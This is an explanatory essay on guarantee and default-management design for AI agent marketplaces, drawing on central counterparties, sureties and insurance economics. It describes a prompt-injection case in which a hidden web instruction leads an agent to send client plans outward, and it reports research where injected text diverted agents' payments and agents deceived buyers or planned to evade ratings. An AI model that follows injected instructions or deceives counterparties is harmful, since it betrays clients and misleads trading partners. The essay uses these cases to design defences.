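Members of a shared fund pay for failures they didn't cause. Chris Perkins of Citigroup objected to this at FIA's conference after the Nasdaq default, noting that 166 members had shared the €107 million. "That's not defaulter pays," he said. John Davidson of the Options Clearing Corporation, a US clearing house, replied in effect that every CCP needs a balance. A CCP has to decide how much to rely on margin, which the defaulter pays, and how much on the default fund, which makes the survivors pay.

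The survivors' share costs them little when failures are rare and independent. In the example with ten members, a CCP without a shared fund would need another 40 of margin from each member to cover a loss of 100. With the fund, each member posts another 10 instead, saving 30 but taking on a small risk of paying for another member's losses.

Equal contributions are harder to defend if some members are much more careful than others. Suppose half of a hub's deployers fail on 2% of jobs and half on 8%, and each failure costs the fund $1,000. An equal charge would be $50 a job. The careful deployers would pay $30 a job more than their failures cost, and the careless ones $30 less. If the careful deployers left, the charge would rise to $80. The hub could instead charge $20 and $80 from the start, but it would need reliable failure rates, which a new agent doesn't have.

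Supporters of pooling argue that sharing losses also gives members a reason to police the rules, which is plausible in a small group. If one of ten members fails and costs the fund $25,000, the other nine lose almost $2,800 each, enough to justify checking how a fellow member tests its agents. A larger fund is better at spreading independent losses, but with 1,000 members, each would lose about $25 from the same failure, and hardly anyone would bother to check.

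US reactor operators show that mutual policing can work. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Their main motive was probably the risk that another accident would turn the public and the government against every US reactor, rather than the retrospective premiums.

The Nasdaq case is less encouraging. Its members each lost about €645,000 on average from the fund, so they had good reason to object to Aas's position beforehand. But they couldn't see the stress tests, and Reuters reports that the two increases in the fund that summer were their only warnings. A hub that expected deployers to police one another would have to show them failure rates and how many agents relied on each model, information that some deployers would consider a commercial secret.

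Members can also fairly complain if the hub decides whom to admit but loses very little itself. Nasdaq Clearing paid 6% of the loss, and in the ten-member example the CCP loses 5 whether one member fails or four. The Bank of England's *Ensuring the resilience of CCPs* (2025) proposed a second tranche of CCPs' own capital, phased in over two years. The CCPs' trade association responded, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione, that this would not usefully improve CCPs' incentives. Matthias Graulich of Eurex Clearing had told FIA's conference that putting up capital equal to 10% of the default fund would cost his firm two years of profits. A hub could pass some of that cost on in fees, and deployers might accept higher fees from a hub with more to lose.

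Separate funds could settle part of the dispute. Nasdaq Clearing had one for each of its three services, so members that cleared only financial products did not pay for losses on Aas's electricity trades. A hub could likewise have one fund for agents that look up prices and another for agents that trade with clients' money. Deployers of lookup agents would then not pay for a trading agent's mistake. But the trading fund would have fewer members than a single shared fund, and a larger share of them might use the same model.

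## Handing a failed agent's unfinished work to a substitute

A shared fund can repay the manufacturer for a market study that never arrives, but the manufacturer still has no study. When a member fails, a CCP also finds somebody to take over the member's contracts. Similarly, a hub could try to find another agent to take over B's unfinished research.

### How a CCP replaces a failed member

When X failed, the CCP still had to buy 300 tonnes of sugar from Y and had nobody to sell them to. Before restoring a matched book, it would normally hedge by making a trade that gains money when X's position loses it. The CCP could have sold 300 tonnes for a neighbouring delivery month as soon as X missed its payment, when the price was $480. By the time it found a buyer at $470, the hedge would have gained about $3,000, halving its $6,000 loss.

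The CCP then sells the position, often by auction. CPMI-IOSCO's *Central counterparty default management auctions* (2020) explains that the winner takes the hedge along with the position. Bidders therefore face less risk and can offer better prices. A CCP can also split a large portfolio into pieces that more firms can afford.

Inviting more bidders usually improves the price, but it also increases the risk that somebody will leak what the CCP has to sell and move the market against it. One remedy is to ask every bidder for both a buying and a selling price, without revealing which one the CCP needs. After Einar Aas defaulted in 2018, Nasdaq Clearing considered which members could take on a significant part of his position and invited only four of its 166 commodities members to bid, according to Nasdaq's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018).

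A failed member may also have clients who trade through it and have done nothing wrong. The CCP tries to move their positions and collateral to another member, a process called porting. CCP Global's *Primer on Portability* (2024) says that other members generally have no duty to accept these clients. A member that accepts one has to check the client's identity and credit and set up an account, which can take weeks or months. The CCP usually has only a few days before it must close the positions, so clients who have already appointed a backup member are much more likely to keep their trades.

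### Lehman Brothers' swaps

LCH.Clearnet, a London CCP now called LCH, declared Lehman Brothers in default at 9:15 on Monday 15 September 2008. Six traders from member banks began hedging Lehman's interest rate swaps 25 minutes later (de Terán, Financial News, 2008). The $9 trillion portfolio contained 66,390 trades in five major currencies. LCH.Clearnet auctioned the trades in each currency separately between 24 September and 3 October, according to its *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008).

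The process took 18 days. It used about $700 million, or 35%, of the $2 billion of initial margin Lehman had posted, according to CCP Global's *The Lehman Case*. The default fund lost nothing. Lehman's many derivatives outside CCPs took several years to settle, partly because the two sides had to agree on what each contract was worth.

The 35% figure may understate the cost of closing the swaps. The finance professor Varma accepts a reader's point that LCH.Clearnet could draw on spare margin from Lehman's other markets while it dealt with the swaps. Auctions at the Chicago exchange CME went less smoothly that week. Bidders including Goldman Sachs and Barclays demanded $1.2 billion in additional margin to take over Lehman's positions, according to Business Standard's *Lehman may have grounds to sue Goldman, Barclays*.

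LCH.Clearnet's worst delay came from missing records. In some of its other markets, Lehman had mixed clients' positions with its own, so LCH.Clearnet couldn't tell which ones to transfer. De Terán recounts that Lehman's traders didn't answer their phones and that the administrators at first supplied coded printouts instead of usable data. LCH.Clearnet lost about 36 hours before it could identify the clients' positions. Its chief executive said that if its business hadn't been spread across several markets, it would probably have had to close those positions, leaving many clients unhedged.

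### Why one dealer can replace another

The auctions worked because any large dealer could take over a swap. A swap obliges its holder to make payments that follow a formula, and the other side doesn't care who makes them. LCH.Clearnet told Energy Risk in a 2010 interview that 97% of the trades it cleared differed in their dates, rates or other terms. But a dealer could price each one from its written terms and carry it out without asking Lehman anything.

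LCH.Clearnet had also recruited the substitutes in advance. Dealers joining its swap service had to promise to supply staff for a default and to take on a failed member's risk. LCH.Clearnet's *SwapClear* (2009) lists the other conditions, including a swap portfolio of at least $1 trillion and $5 billion of capital. If the auctions failed, LCH.Clearnet could allocate the remaining swaps to its members. Applicants today must show that they can value a defaulted portfolio and bid for it, according to LCH's *Risk Management*.

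A hub could similarly require deployers to name a qualified backup for each job, but the backup would have no formula for finishing B's study.

### What a builder's surety can do

Construction offers a closer precedent, because a half-built school, like a half-written study, is hard to hand over. When a builder fails, the surety behind its performance bond generally has three choices. It can lend the builder money to finish, which makes sense if the builder is competent but short of cash. It can hire a replacement or find one for the owner. Or it can pay the owner's extra costs, up to the amount of the bond.

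Suppose a school costs $1 million and the builder fails after completing 60% of it and receiving $600,000. A replacement asks for $520,000 to finish. The owner contributes the $400,000 it hasn't yet paid, and the surety pays the other $120,000. The replacement charges more than $400,000 because it has to inspect somebody else's work and may have to correct hidden faults. The surety usually investigates the default before choosing how to respond, and the site may stand idle for weeks.

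The Agentic Risk Standard adopts only part of this model. Although Hua and colleagues list performance bonds among its inspirations, their underwriter promises the client only money. That may be enough for a currency exchange, but the manufacturer wants its study by Friday, so a hub should also consider the surety's other two choices.

Suppose B fails at noon on Thursday with 60% of the research done, and the study is due at noon on Friday. The research takes 20 hours and costs $50, on top of the $50 B spends on data and computing. A substitute, agent E, works at the same speed and price. The hub needs six hours to find E, and E needs four hours and $10 to check B's work before continuing.

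| Choice | Cost of remaining work | Time until the study is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Lend B money to finish | $20 | 8 hours |
| Have E continue B's work | $30 | 18 hours |
| Have E start again | $50 | 26 hours |
| Pay compensation | Up to B's $800 bond | No study |

These figures assume that E can use the data and computing B has already bought. Lending to B is cheapest, but it helps only if B stopped for lack of money. If E starts over, it will miss the deadline by two hours. The money for E can come from the $100 in escrow, much as the owner's unpaid $400,000 helped to finish the school.

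### What E needs from B

E needs a copy of B's draft, but it also needs to know what B promised, what B has already done in the outside world, and who is waiting for the result.

| Item | For B's study | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The question, deadline and acceptance test, with any later changes | E answers the original question after A has changed it |
| State of the work | The draft, sources, unfinished sections and known doubts | E repeats work or trusts a passage that B meant to correct |
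| Record of actions | Orders, payments and messages, with their results | E pays twice or contacts the same people again |
| Credentials | Access to the manufacturer's files and any paid services | E can't work, or B can still spend money |
| Rights in data | C's licence and any limits on sharing | E breaks the licence by opening the file |
| Dependants | A, and any other agent waiting for part of the study | Others act on an old draft or miss the new delivery time |

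The hub should ask whoever issued B's credentials to cancel them and give E new ones, limited to the remaining work. If E used B's credentials instead, they would have to stay valid, and B could restart after a crash and continue the same job alongside E, with both placing orders.

B must also keep each client's work separate. CCP Global says porting is hardest when a member holds many clients' positions in one account with a single net amount of collateral, because one client's share of the collateral may not cover its positions once they leave the group. If B keeps notes for ten clients in one file, the hub can't give E the notes for A without exposing the other nine clients' notes. The hub could require separate files and store a copy of each after every major step, so that it doesn't have to search a failed deployer's computers as LCH.Clearnet did at Lehman.

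### Finishing the study without paying twice

B bought C's data on Tuesday, and B's records show a $30 payment and a delivered file. For D's computing, the records show only that B was about to pay $20 when it stopped, so B may have failed just before or just after paying.

E can't find out by trying again. An x402 authorisation normally works only once, but E would sign a new one from its own wallet, and the blockchain would treat it as a separate purchase. Instead, E can proceed as follows:

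1. Wait until the hub has cancelled B's credentials.
2. List every order that B intended to place, with its reference number.
3. For each order without a recorded result, check the blockchain for a payment and ask the seller what it received.
4. If the order didn't go through, place it again under the original reference number.

The last step protects E if D's reply was wrong or B's payment arrives late, provided that D's system treats a repeated reference number as the same order. Programmers call such a request idempotent because sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. The method requires B to have recorded each order before placing it. The method also applies to messages. If B had already asked 40 companies for interviews, E should wait for their replies instead of writing to them again.

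Repeating both purchases would cost $50, while continuing B's work saves only $20 over restarting the research, so a poor record of payments could cost more than a lost draft.

### When to start again

Continuing is risky because B's work may contain a fault that E's check misses. Suppose E discovers such a fault only after finishing, and then has to redo all the research. If L is the cost of the full research, w is the share B completed, v is the cost of checking it and p is the chance of a hidden fault, continuing costs

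v + (1 − w)L + pL

on average, while starting again costs L. Continuing is cheaper if

v/L + p < w.

Here v/L is 0.2 and w is 0.6, so E should continue if the chance of a hidden fault is below 40%. If that chance is 10%, continuing costs $35 on average.

But the 60% figure is B's own estimate, and B may have left the hardest part until last. If the finished part saves E only a quarter of the work, E should continue only if the chance of a hidden fault is below 5%. The deadline can also matter more than the cost. A manufacturer with a board meeting on Friday afternoon might prefer a study that is two hours late to one that may be wrong, while another client might risk an error to get the study on time.

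A hub also has to discover the failure early enough. Kubitza and Oehmke (2026), in *Margins as Canaries in the Coal Mine*, argue that a margin call can be useful because it makes a weak member default before its contracts mature. The CCP can then transfer the contracts while their outcome is still uncertain and other firms are willing to share the risk. By the maturity date, the payment is known, and a replacement would demand at least that amount to take over the contract.

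This is a theoretical result about financial contracts, but unfinished work has a similar problem. E would have time to finish the study if it took over at noon on Thursday, but not at midnight. The hub could require B to submit its sources on Tuesday and a partial draft on Wednesday, so that B would miss an early deadline if it were in difficulty.

### Research on recovery

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that existing methods of dividing work among agents rely on simple rules and handle unexpected failures poorly. They propose that delegating a task should include a clear transfer of authority and responsibility, but their framework is conceptual.

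Chang and Geng's *SagaLLM* (2025) adapts a database technique called a saga, which divides a long task into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. If a travel plan fails after the system has booked a hotel, the system cancels the booking. This works for reversible actions, but D can't take back computing that B has already used.

Agents can needlessly repeat completed steps even without a handover. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in systems of cooperating agents into 14 types, and this repetition was among the most frequent.

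It is also hard to tell from an agent's records where it went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues asked language models to find the cause of failures in the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2%. A hub that restored B's work from a saved copy would need to know which copies came before the mistake, and 14.2% accuracy is far too low for that, though newer models may do better.

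None of these four papers measured how often a new agent successfully finishes another agent's work. A hub would need that figure for each type of job before it could promise a substitute.

### Crashes and misconduct

If B crashed because its server lost power, its saved work is probably as reliable as it was before the crash. The hub might simply restart B, or let E continue from the latest saved copy. B's deployer has good reason to help, and B may deserve payment for the part it completed.

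If the hub removed B for stealing data or inventing sources, it should assume that B's records may be false too. It should cancel B's credentials before telling B's deployer, keep an untouched copy of the files as evidence, and reconstruct what happened from C, D and the blockchain. The chance of a hidden fault could easily exceed 40%, in which case E should start again. E can still save money by using C's data if it gets a fresh copy directly from C.

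A third possibility is that an outsider compromised B without its deployer's knowledge. For example, B may have read a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the manufacturer's plans to an outside address, and copied that instruction into its notes. If E reads the notes as guidance, it may follow the instruction too. Passing E only a list of sources and a table of figures would reduce this risk, but would remove the explanations that make B's work worth continuing. The hub could instead restore a copy from before the attack, if it knew when the attack began.

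### Finding a substitute that people will accept

E may also repeat B's mistake if both run on the same model. If B failed because its deployer lost power, E can safely use the same model. If B misread the manufacturer's question, a different model would be a better choice, though different models share many errors, and E might need longer to understand notes that another model wrote.

If a defect in a popular model stops many agents at once, there may not be enough substitutes. Of a hub's ten backup agents, for example, six might use the defective model and the other four might already be busy. The CCP that Kubitza and Oehmke describe can likewise replace weak members only if it can find outsiders with enough resources to take their place. CPMI-IOSCO also advises CCPs to consider how much risk each bidder can take on.

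The people involved may also reject a capable substitute. The manufacturer may not want a competitor's agent to see its product plans, and C may have licensed its data only to B's deployer. As with novation, the hub needs their consent, and six hours may not be enough to get it. The contracts could name acceptable substitutes from the start, as clients of a CCP's members can appoint a backup.

If C still refuses, E could ask C to run the remaining searches itself and send only the results, or buy similar data elsewhere. If A refuses, the escrow should return its $100, and the hub can pay any compensation it has promised.

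## How a guarantee weakens the checking of counterparties

If the manufacturer expects the hub to provide a substitute or compensation whenever an agent fails, it has less reason to find out beforehand whether B is any good. If many clients stop checking the agents they hire, more jobs will fail and the hub will have more losses to cover.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking an agent takes money or time, for example to buy a report on its past work or to read samples. The client gains from the check only by avoiding losses, and a guarantee moves some of those losses to the hub and its other members. Checking then takes the client as much money and time as before but benefits it less, so the client stops checking once the guarantee covers enough of its losses.

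If L is the loss from a failed job and s is the share of it that the client bears, a client that cares only about its average costs will check if

s × (fall in the probability of failure) × L ≥ cost of checking.

Suppose a failed job costs $1,000, and a $10 check lowers the chance of failure from 6% to 2% by steering the client to a better agent. Without a guarantee, the check saves the client $40 on average. If the hub covers 80% of the loss, the check saves the client only $8, less than its price, so the client doesn't check. The client checks only if its share of the loss, s, is at least 25%.

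With full cover, 1,000 clients would together save $10,000 by not checking, while the hub's expected losses would rise from $20,000 to $60,000. The clients would eventually pay for the increase through higher fees. But no client could noticeably lower its own fee by checking, because its counterparties' failures would cause only a tiny part of the hub's losses.

A narrow guarantee does much less harm. If the hub refunds only the $100 fee for a study whose failure costs the manufacturer $5,000, the manufacturer still bears 98% of the loss. A guarantee on a ten-cent lookup makes no difference to checking, because nobody would pay $10 to check the seller anyway. The problem arises when a hub covers most of a loss large enough to justify checking the seller.

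### What a CCP can insure

In *Clearing, Counterparty Risk and Aggregate Risk*, Biais, Heider and Hoerova (2012) asked how much counterparty risk a CCP should take from its members. In their model, each buyer owns an asset that may lose value and buys protection from a seller that may default. A buyer can spend money to find a seller that is less likely to default.

If the buyers' losses are independent, fees from buyers who don't need a payout cover those who do, and the CCP doesn't need the sellers' money. Buyers are then better off not checking at all. More of their sellers default, but this does no harm.

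That result assumes that the sellers' total output is the same whether or not buyers check, so a check only changes who deals with whom. This assumption doesn't fit agents well. A client that hires a good agent instead of a bad one gets a useful study instead of a worthless one, whereas pooling can only spread the cost of worthless studies among clients.

Pooling also fails when everybody loses at once. In an invented example, 100 buyers each own an asset worth $200 in a good year and $100 in a bad one, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. To give everyone $150 in a bad year, the CCP needs $5,000 from the sellers. A seller has $120 if it survives and nothing if it defaults. If the buyers have checked their sellers and 80 of the 100 survive, the sellers have $9,600, which is more than enough. If the buyers haven't checked and only 30 survive, the sellers have $3,600, and each buyer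 ends up with $136 instead of $150.

If the CCP can see whether buyers check their sellers, it can require them to do so and still insure them fully. Otherwise, full insurance removes buyers' reason to check, so the CCP has to leave them with some loss when their own sellers default. It can still protect them against years when defaults are high across the market, which their checking can't prevent. This assumes that asking buyers and sellers wouldn't reliably reveal whether the buyers had checked, since a buyer and seller might agree to lie.

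In the best contract that Biais and colleagues found, the CCP arranges for buyers to receive less after a default and more when their sellers survive. It doesn't rely on smaller payouts alone, because buyers need money most after a default. A hub could similarly give a rebate to clients whose jobs succeed.

### Who can learn what

Central clearing can lose information even if nobody takes more risk. *Transparency and collateral* (Antinolfi, Carapella and Carli, 2018) models lenders who can pay to find out how much of a borrower's income they could collect. Only the lender and borrower can verify the answer. When they deal directly, the lender has good reason to find out, because collateral is expensive and a reliable borrower needs less of it. A CCP has to persuade the lender both to investigate and to report honestly.

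If the CCP can do that, central clearing is better for everyone. If it can't, it has to set the same terms for all borrowers, so it asks for too much collateral from some and too little from others. Lenders may then prefer to clear their own trades, if investigating borrowers isn't too expensive. In that case, a rule forcing them to use the CCP would make them worse off.

Kuong and Maurin (2024), in *The Design of a Central Counterparty*, considered letting the CCP do the checking. Pooling losses weakens members' incentive to monitor each other, so they may hire the CCP to monitor everyone. Because they can't see whether it does so, they have to pay it more than the monitoring costs to give it a reason to do the work. This extra payment shrinks as the CCP monitors more members, so central monitoring suits large markets if collateral is cheap enough.

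The cheapest way to motivate the CCP to monitor its members is to pay it only if none of them defaults. The CCP also contributes capital, which it loses if any member defaults. Kuong and Maurin argue that a CCP with little capital at stake may still have a strong incentive to monitor, because it can also lose its pay. A hub couldn't copy this contract exactly, because a hub that handles many jobs would almost never be paid. If each job has an independent 2% chance of failing, a hub with 100 jobs has a 13% chance of seeing no failures, and a hub with 1,000 jobs has almost no chance.

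Antinolfi and colleagues assume that a CCP can't discover what a lender can, while Kuong and Maurin assume that it can monitor members at the same cost as they can monitor one another. For agents, the better assumption depends on the job. A hub can test computing as easily as any client can, but it may not know what the manufacturer needs from a market study.

Evidence from real markets is indirect. Antinolfi and colleagues cite Bignon and Vuillemey (2016), who studied a Paris clearing house for sugar futures that failed in 1974, after a large member failed. The clearing house couldn't directly monitor the investors behind its members' trades and charged every member the same margin. Antinolfi and colleagues also cite Loon and Zhong (2014), who found that trading in credit default swaps increased when CCPs began to clear them. Both findings fit the model of Antinolfi and colleagues, but neither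 shows that members checked less because they had a guarantee.

A guarantee can also be worth having even if it reduces checking. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, cite research on eBay by Hui and colleagues (2016) as evidence that buyer protection can improve on ratings alone.

### How well agents check now

A guarantee can weaken agents' checking of counterparties only if they already check them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied how agents choose businesses in a simulated market built mainly by Microsoft researchers. Agents acting for customers searched for a restaurant or a contractor, questioned the businesses' agents and accepted an offer.

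The agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4.1, at the low end, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. Taking the first offer can be sensible if it meets the customer's needs at a good price. But most models also contacted only a few of the businesses they found, and their customers did worse when there were more to choose from. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit, minus what they paid, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

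Bansal and colleagues also gave some businesses dishonest descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews and text disguised as an instruction to choose that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, that text often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Agents did much better when the search returned only the three best matches, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then came close to the best possible result.

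Those are 2025 models making one-off purchases. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, in simulated second-hand markets lasting several weeks. Under ordinary instructions, the tested agents agreed to 916 deals as sellers. In 141 of these (15.4%), the sale went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had claimed.

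The scoring rules imply that the buyer had inspected the item first in 137 of those 141 cases. But the simulated inspection returned only the quality value stored with the listing, so it couldn't reveal the problem.

Agents sometimes skipped checks that would have helped. In three earlier 30-day markets, Wang and colleagues counted 458 cases in which an agent confirmed a deal too early, either before delivery was due or before a meeting at which the buyer could have inspected the item. Of these, 321 were in the market that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Agents seemed harder to mislead about reputation. They received 282 unsupported claims about reputation across the three markets and acted on none of them.

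Neither experiment included a guarantee, so they can't show whether agents would check less with one. An agent doesn't lose its own money, and its deployer decides how much to spend on checking. If the manufacturer knew that the hub would pay for failures, it might tell A to buy faster and stop ordering reports. Running the same simulated market with and without a guarantee would test this only if the people or programs instructing the agents could respond to the guarantee.

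Instructions do seem to matter. Wang and colleagues measured how often the tested agents completed a purchase in which the seller had described the item falsely, did not have it or had promised it to more than one buyer. The share of such purchases rose from 14% to 19% when the agents were given targets and deadlines. Some sellers were under the same pressure, so careless buying may not explain the whole increase.

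### One checker for everyone

If agents check badly, a guarantee causes little useful checking to be lost. Suppose that A's own $10 check lowers the chance of failure only from 6% to 5.5%. The check saves $5 on average, so it isn't worth buying even if the manufacturer bears the whole loss. A hub with a better check could lower the chance to 2% and reuse the result for many clients. If 20 clients want to hire the same agent, they would spend $200 on separate checks, while the hub would spend $10.

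A hub can also detect problems that no single client can. In BazaarBench, all five tested models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, even under ordinary instructions. Each buyer could see only its own deal, but a hub that recorded every deal could catch the second promise. It could also catch an agent that sold the same hour of computing twice.

But if the hub makes a mistake, it affects everyone who relies on the hub's check. Suppose that 100 clients are considering a bad agent that would cost each of them $1,000, and that any check has a 20% chance of missing the problem. If the clients check independently, about 20 hire the agent and lose about $20,000 in total. If the hub checks once for everyone, there is a 20% chance that all 100 hire it and lose $100,000. The average loss is the same, but the hub has to prepare for a much larger loss. The difference would be smaller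 if the clients' own agents ran on similar models and missed the same problems.

The hub would also lack some of the client's knowledge. It can test whether B usually cites real sources, but the client can better judge whether B understands the manufacturer's industry. The hub could therefore do the general checks while the manufacturer judges whether B suits this job. The manufacturer would still need something at stake to take its part seriously.

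Clients can also discipline agents by threatening to stop trading with them. In Koeppl's model, this works best when new trading partners are neither too easy nor too hard to find. Losing a partner does little harm when others are easy to find, and nobody believes a threat to leave when they are very hard to find. Sellers of cheap, interchangeable services to agents probably have little to fear from losing one client. A client with a full guarantee may not bother to leave.

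### Keeping a reason to check

In the example, the check costs $10 and lowers the chance of failure by four percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the client would lose at least $250 from a failure ($10 ÷ 0.04). The table shows how different remedies could preserve the client's incentive to check or give the hub a reason to check instead.

| Remedy | Example | Effect on the client | Effect on the hub |
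|---|---|---|---|
| Deductible | The client bears the first $250 of any loss | s is 25% for a $1,000 loss | Pays less, but gains no new reason to check |
| Coverage limit | The hub pays at most $750 | s is 25% for a $1,000 loss, but zero up to $750 | Knows the most it can lose on a job |
| Price based on risk | Cover costs $20 for a safe agent and $60 for a risky one | Saves $40 by choosing the safe agent, even if s is zero | Has to know which agents are safe |
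| Hub's own capital | The hub bears the first $30,000 of losses on 1,000 jobs | s stays the same | Loses money if it doesn't check |
| Published failure records | The cost of a check falls to $2 | Checks if s is at least 5% | Gains no new reason to check unless the records also expose its own mistakes |

A $250 deductible and a $750 coverage limit both leave the client to bear $250 of a $1,000 loss, but they differ for other losses. With the deductible, a client that might lose $5,000 would still bear $250, enough to justify the check. With the limit, it would bear $4,250, which might ruin a small deployer. Under the same limit, a client that might lose only $500 would have no reason to check, because the hub would pay the whole loss.

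If 2% of jobs fail despite the checks, the deductible also costs clients an average of $5 a job that full cover would have paid. That is a modest price for preventing $40 of expected losses with a $10 check, but it is wasted if the clients can't check well.

Risk-based pricing can reward clients for choosing carefully without making them bear any loss, but only if the hub can tell safe agents from risky ones.

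For checking to be worthwhile to the hub, its own capital has to cover more than the losses that would occur even with checks. With checks, 1,000 jobs produce about $20,000 of losses, and without checks about $60,000. A hub that bore only the first $15,000 would lose nearly all of it either way, so checking would save it almost nothing. If failures are independent and the hub spends $10 a job on checks, it needs to bear about the first $30,000. It would then save about $10,000 by checking, which is what the checks cost. If it could use each check for many jobs, it would need less capital.

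Who owns the CCP also affects these incentives. Biais and colleagues warn that a profit-making CCP might offer full cover, keep the fees in good years and rely on a government rescue in bad ones. They favour a CCP owned by the buyers it protects. Kuong and Maurin find that an outside owner can work better in a large market, but in their model the owner's pay depends on preventing defaults.

Published records make checking easier, but sellers may try to get around them. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) predicts that ratings will influence trade more when they come from verifiable transactions. When Lei and colleagues questioned simulated sellers running on GPT-4o about their plans, every seller showed an intention to exploit the final rounds, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it, and about 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. These results don't show how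 often the sellers acted on those intentions.

Lei and colleagues also tested a deposit that rewarded buyers for exposing false claims. A seller could back a claim of high quality with $8, which went to the buyer, minus a $1 fee, if the buyer showed that the claim was false. The average number of fake sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0. But a deceived buyer who lost $4 on the product gained $7 from the challenge, for a net gain of $3. The deposit therefore gave buyers a reason to check what they had bought, but little reason to avoid dishonest sellers. The benefit also depended on the setup. When sellers faced financial pressure and could message one another, fake sales averaged below ten even without deposits, and during a price war deposits made little difference.

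*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) proposes combining shared reserves that cover agents' failures with reputation scores and a registry of who operates each agent. The scores and registry would make checks easier, but clients would have a reason to use them only if they still bore some of the loss.

A hub could cover small jobs fully and apply the deductible only to larger ones. If a check costs $10, nobody would check a job whose failure cost less than $250, so covering such jobs fully would not weaken anyone's incentive to check. Clients might then split a $1,000 job into five $200 jobs to get full cover, so the hub would have to treat related jobs for the same client as one.
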